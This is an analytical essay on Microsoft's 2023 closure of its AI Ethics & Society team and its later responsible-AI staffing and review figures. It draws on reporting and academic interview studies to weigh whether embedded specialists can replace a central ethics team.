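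The clearest sign that Microsoft was in a hurry is an email that Sam Schillace, a technology executive there, sent in March 2023, the month of the closure. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later". He wrote that the first company to introduce a product would win in the long term, and that the difference was sometimes a matter of weeks. Ethics & Society worked on the opposite assumption, that designers should look for harms before a launch. The Times did not report that Schillace had any part in closing the team, so his email is evidence of the mood among Microsoft's executives but not of how they decided to close it.

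The Times also established that the few members who remained after October worked on the Bing chatbot, which the March coverage had left unclear. They joined daily meetings with the product team as it raced to launch. They did not prevent the chatbot's early failures, but there were only about seven of them, and the Times did not describe what they advised before the launch. Afterwards they recorded their remaining concerns that users could come to depend on the tool or believe its wrong answers, and that some might mistake a chatbot that called itself "I" and used emojis for a human. Microsoft eliminated their posts four weeks after the launch.

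An email quoted in the article supports Microsoft's case. In December 2022 Montgomery told the remaining members that their work was still vital and that more teams "will also need our help". If he meant it, Microsoft had not already decided to get rid of them for slowing things down, and something changed between December and March. The obvious possible cause is the 10,000 job cuts that Nadella announced in January. The team may also have looked less necessary once Bing had launched, or Montgomery may just have been reassuring them, as he did in October when he said the team was not going away.

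On this evidence, speed explains the October transfers well. The job cuts better explain the timing of the March closure, but they don't explain why Microsoft picked these seven posts. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team until Elon Musk laid her off in November 2022 along with all but one of its 18 members, offered an explanation that covers both. She told the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the website Prasashan, that AI ethics is "seen as a cost center, not a revenue center". A company that thinks this way will cut ethics staff when it needs savings, whether or not they have ever delayed a product. However, Chowdhury was describing the industry, and she shared no inside knowledge of Microsoft's decision with the Post.

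### What the staff numbers leave out

Some reporters were sceptical of Microsoft's reply. Gizmodo pointed out that the company's wording had changed between its first two statements. It then contrasted the reassurances with the former employees' account, in which Ethics & Society had turned the Office of Responsible AI's broad ideas into product changes. In May, Mackie reported Crampton's figures in the Redmond Channel Partner article *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'*, writing that "just 129" people worked on responsible AI full time.

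Mackie added the word "just". Readers could not tell whether 129 was a small number, because Crampton had given neither an earlier figure nor how much time the part-time staff put in. The most useful comparison would have been with September 2022, before the transfers began.

A headcount also doesn't measure a team's power. A small team that can delay a launch may protect the public better than a large one that can only advise. The Times reported an example at Google, where two reviewers in the Responsible Innovation group assessed the company's chatbot, Bard, in March 2023 and recommended blocking its imminent release. Two people familiar with the process said that the group's director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected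 mistaken assumptions and listed further risks. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March.

On either account, Google had a specialist group whose members did their job but could not stop the product. Any headcount of responsible AI staff would still have included both reviewers. The episode is also awkward for Microsoft's critics, because it shows that a company can keep its ethics team and still launch a product over the team's objections.

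Microsoft's next staff figures were more favourable to the company. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) said that Microsoft's "responsible AI community" grew by 16.6 percent in the second half of 2023, from 350 to over 400 people. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that more than half of them worked on responsible AI full time, and that the extra people included existing employees as well as new hires.

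These figures are roughly comparable with Crampton's, because they start from 350, which matches her total. If Microsoft counted the same way both times, its full-time specialists rose by more than 70 in about a year, from 129 to more than 200, while the whole community grew by only about 58. Some people who had been doing the work part time must therefore have moved to it full time, which was one of Crampton's promises. This is the best numerical evidence that Microsoft meant what it said in May 2023. The comparison begins after the closure, so it can't show whether the company had made up for what it lost in the reorganisation.

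*Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), a post by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, also criticized the new total. It guessed that 400 people with mixed duties amounted to about 300 full-time posts. It compared these with an outside estimate that Microsoft had 7,133 AI employees in March 2023, and concluded that at most 4 percent of the company's AI workforce was working on responsible AI. The percentage is shaky because it rests on a guess and combines figures from different years. Crampton's figure of 129 full-time specialists is closer in date to the outside estimate, and would be a little under 2 percent of it.

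The center also objected to what Microsoft counted as responsible AI, including a prototype Excel add-in that helps users assess AI-generated code, and research into when code suggestions are most useful to programmers. The center thought this work sounded more like market research than safety research. A company can certainly make its responsible AI staff look larger by defining the term broadly. But Ethics & Society also did plenty of user research, including the interviews about recording devices in meeting rooms. A definition strict enough to satisfy the center might have excluded much of that team's work.

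Microsoft has not headlined its staff numbers since 2024. The key takeaways of its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) and *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) include no total. The company now describes how it organises the work by listing roles: corporate vice presidents who answer for their part of the business, division-level leads who run the process, and champions embedded in product groups. In its web summary of the 2026 report, Microsoft says it trained nearly 20,000 people, but that number includes policymakers and customers. The headline staff figures can therefore be compared only between 2023 and 2024.

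Microsoft now publishes more about how much reviewing it does. It had processed just over 600 sensitive-use cases from 2019 to May 2023, and the total passed 1,900 by mid-2026. The average over those last three years was about 35 a month, more than double the roughly 14 a month just before Crampton's post. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft also reviewed generative AI products and features before their release nearly 2,500 times. Its AI Red Team, a central group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, conducted 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025.

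These numbers are better evidence than a headcount because they measure work done. They make it hard to argue that Microsoft let its central reviews decline after 2023, though some of the increase must reflect the number of AI products it was releasing. The company breaks down its sensitive-use cases by technology and industry, and over 30 percent of the latest cases involved AI agents or similar systems. It does not break them down by outcome, so readers cannot tell how often a review delayed or stopped a system.

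### Can embedded staff replace a central team?

In March 2023, Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that she had visited Microsoft several years earlier and found that it had embedded ethical principles across the organisation. She believed that Microsoft had wanted to be on the right side this time, but thought the effort was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team in the centre.

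Bryson accepted that Microsoft had made a real effort to embed its principles, but doubted whether the arrangement would last. Chowdhury was more hopeful, even though she had just lost a central team of her own. She told the Post that bringing ethics work closer to product development could have advantages, provided that companies such as Microsoft and Meta were serious about it. Both thought embedding could work, and both worried about what would keep a company committed to it. Gebru, who had come to see companies' internal ethics work as "window dressing", would presumably expect little from either a central team or an embedded one.

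*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives more evidence of how these jobs work in practice. It draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may not be typical, and the paper disguises their names and employers, so readers can't tell whether any of them worked at Microsoft.

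Most of the ethics workers found their colleagues friendly but lacked time and authority, because product managers controlled the schedule and much of the budget, and senior leaders set the launch dates. Teams often consulted the ethics workers only after training a model, when a serious objection meant rushed work before the deadline. A worker called Sam recalled that nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but that teams would say they had to "get to launch".

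Performance targets made this worse. Companies judged product teams on measures such as revenue and monthly users, and harms are hard to express in those terms. One interviewee had interned at a company whose business depended on user engagement. His job was to find proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw evidence strong enough to prove it.

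These findings partly support Microsoft's position and partly weaken it. Embedding specialists avoids the problem of consulting them too late, but it also exposes them to their manager's launch dates and targets. Speaking up also carried personal risks. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected that he would have to blow the whistle and would have no protection if he did.

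Ali and colleagues also heard one of Microsoft's main arguments from a director at another unnamed large company, who had never consulted its fairness team. He said small teams could not keep auditing all of the company's products. This is a fair point about scale, and Crampton made a similar one. He also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms. Leaving ethics work to product teams is risky if their leaders do not think there are problems to find.

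The interviews also suggest a problem that Crampton's post left out. Ethics workers with little formal authority relied on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations broke up. The intern had three bosses in three months. Microsoft kept many of the people when it moved most of Ethics & Society in October 2022, but they would have had to build relationships in their new teams while the company was hurrying to ship products.

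*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on a second set of interviews, with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. They took place between February and July 2023, while Microsoft was closing the team and defending the decision. One interviewee described the main weakness of a separate team: it had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so its members had to "go out and find the products to work with". Those who got access often got it from colleagues who happened to care about fairness and had time to spare.

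Teams placed inside an engineering or product division could see more upcoming projects and plan their work around the riskiest ones. This finding supports keeping the old team at least as much as it supports Microsoft's decision to scatter its members, because Ethics & Society already belonged to an engineering division. Working closer to a product also did not guarantee specialists a consistent role. An applied scientist whose team had tried working inside several product teams said each project brought them in at a different stage, with different resources and a different view of what was going on.

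The study's title refers to what these workers could achieve without authority over products. They made progress when they could present a problem as a matter of legal compliance or product quality, and much less when it was neither. The Ethics & Society team used a similar tactic in its memo on Bing Image Creator, warning that angry artists would damage Microsoft's brand. Ahlawat and colleagues thought future regulation might help, because it would make more ethical concerns a matter of compliance. This would strengthen both embedded staff and central teams.

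More recent research suggests that written rules and a network of champions do not remove the need for someone to explain how the rules apply. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports on a study of one technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI processes. During 2023, the researchers observed three meetings of its central governance team and eight of its project teams, watched a governance specialist work with a data scientist, and interviewed champions and data scientists. They had expected to help refine the organisation's tools, but they found that many practitioners felt little connection to the process and resisted taking part, which was a more pressing problem.

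The researchers studied a single organisation, which they did not name, and warned against generalising from it. Still, their paper's title is very close to what a former member of Ethics & Society had heard from Microsoft's product staff. Deng and Balayn (2026) found related problems more widely in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies of people working in industry. They concluded that these workers still lacked training, consistent support from their organisations and help that suited their daily work. Both work at Microsoft Research, but their conclusions are about the industry, not their employer.

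None of these researchers compared products from companies with a central team to products from companies that relied on embedded staff. They found that authority and early involvement matter a great deal in both arrangements. Embedding specialists helps involve them early, but it doesn't give them more authority unless someone outside the product team can back them up, which is why Bryson's point about the center is persuasive.

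Microsoft's later choices also support her view. It still relies on embedded champions for day-to-day work while building up its central groups. The AI Red Team works independently of product teams, and in 2026 the company reported that it had updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI launched an Emerging Technologies program, which examines new capabilities, such as AI agents that operate a computer, and advises the teams building them before a formal policy exists. Former members of Ethics & Society had described part of their job similarly, as making rules where there were none, so two years after closing that team, Microsoft again had central specialists doing some of its work.
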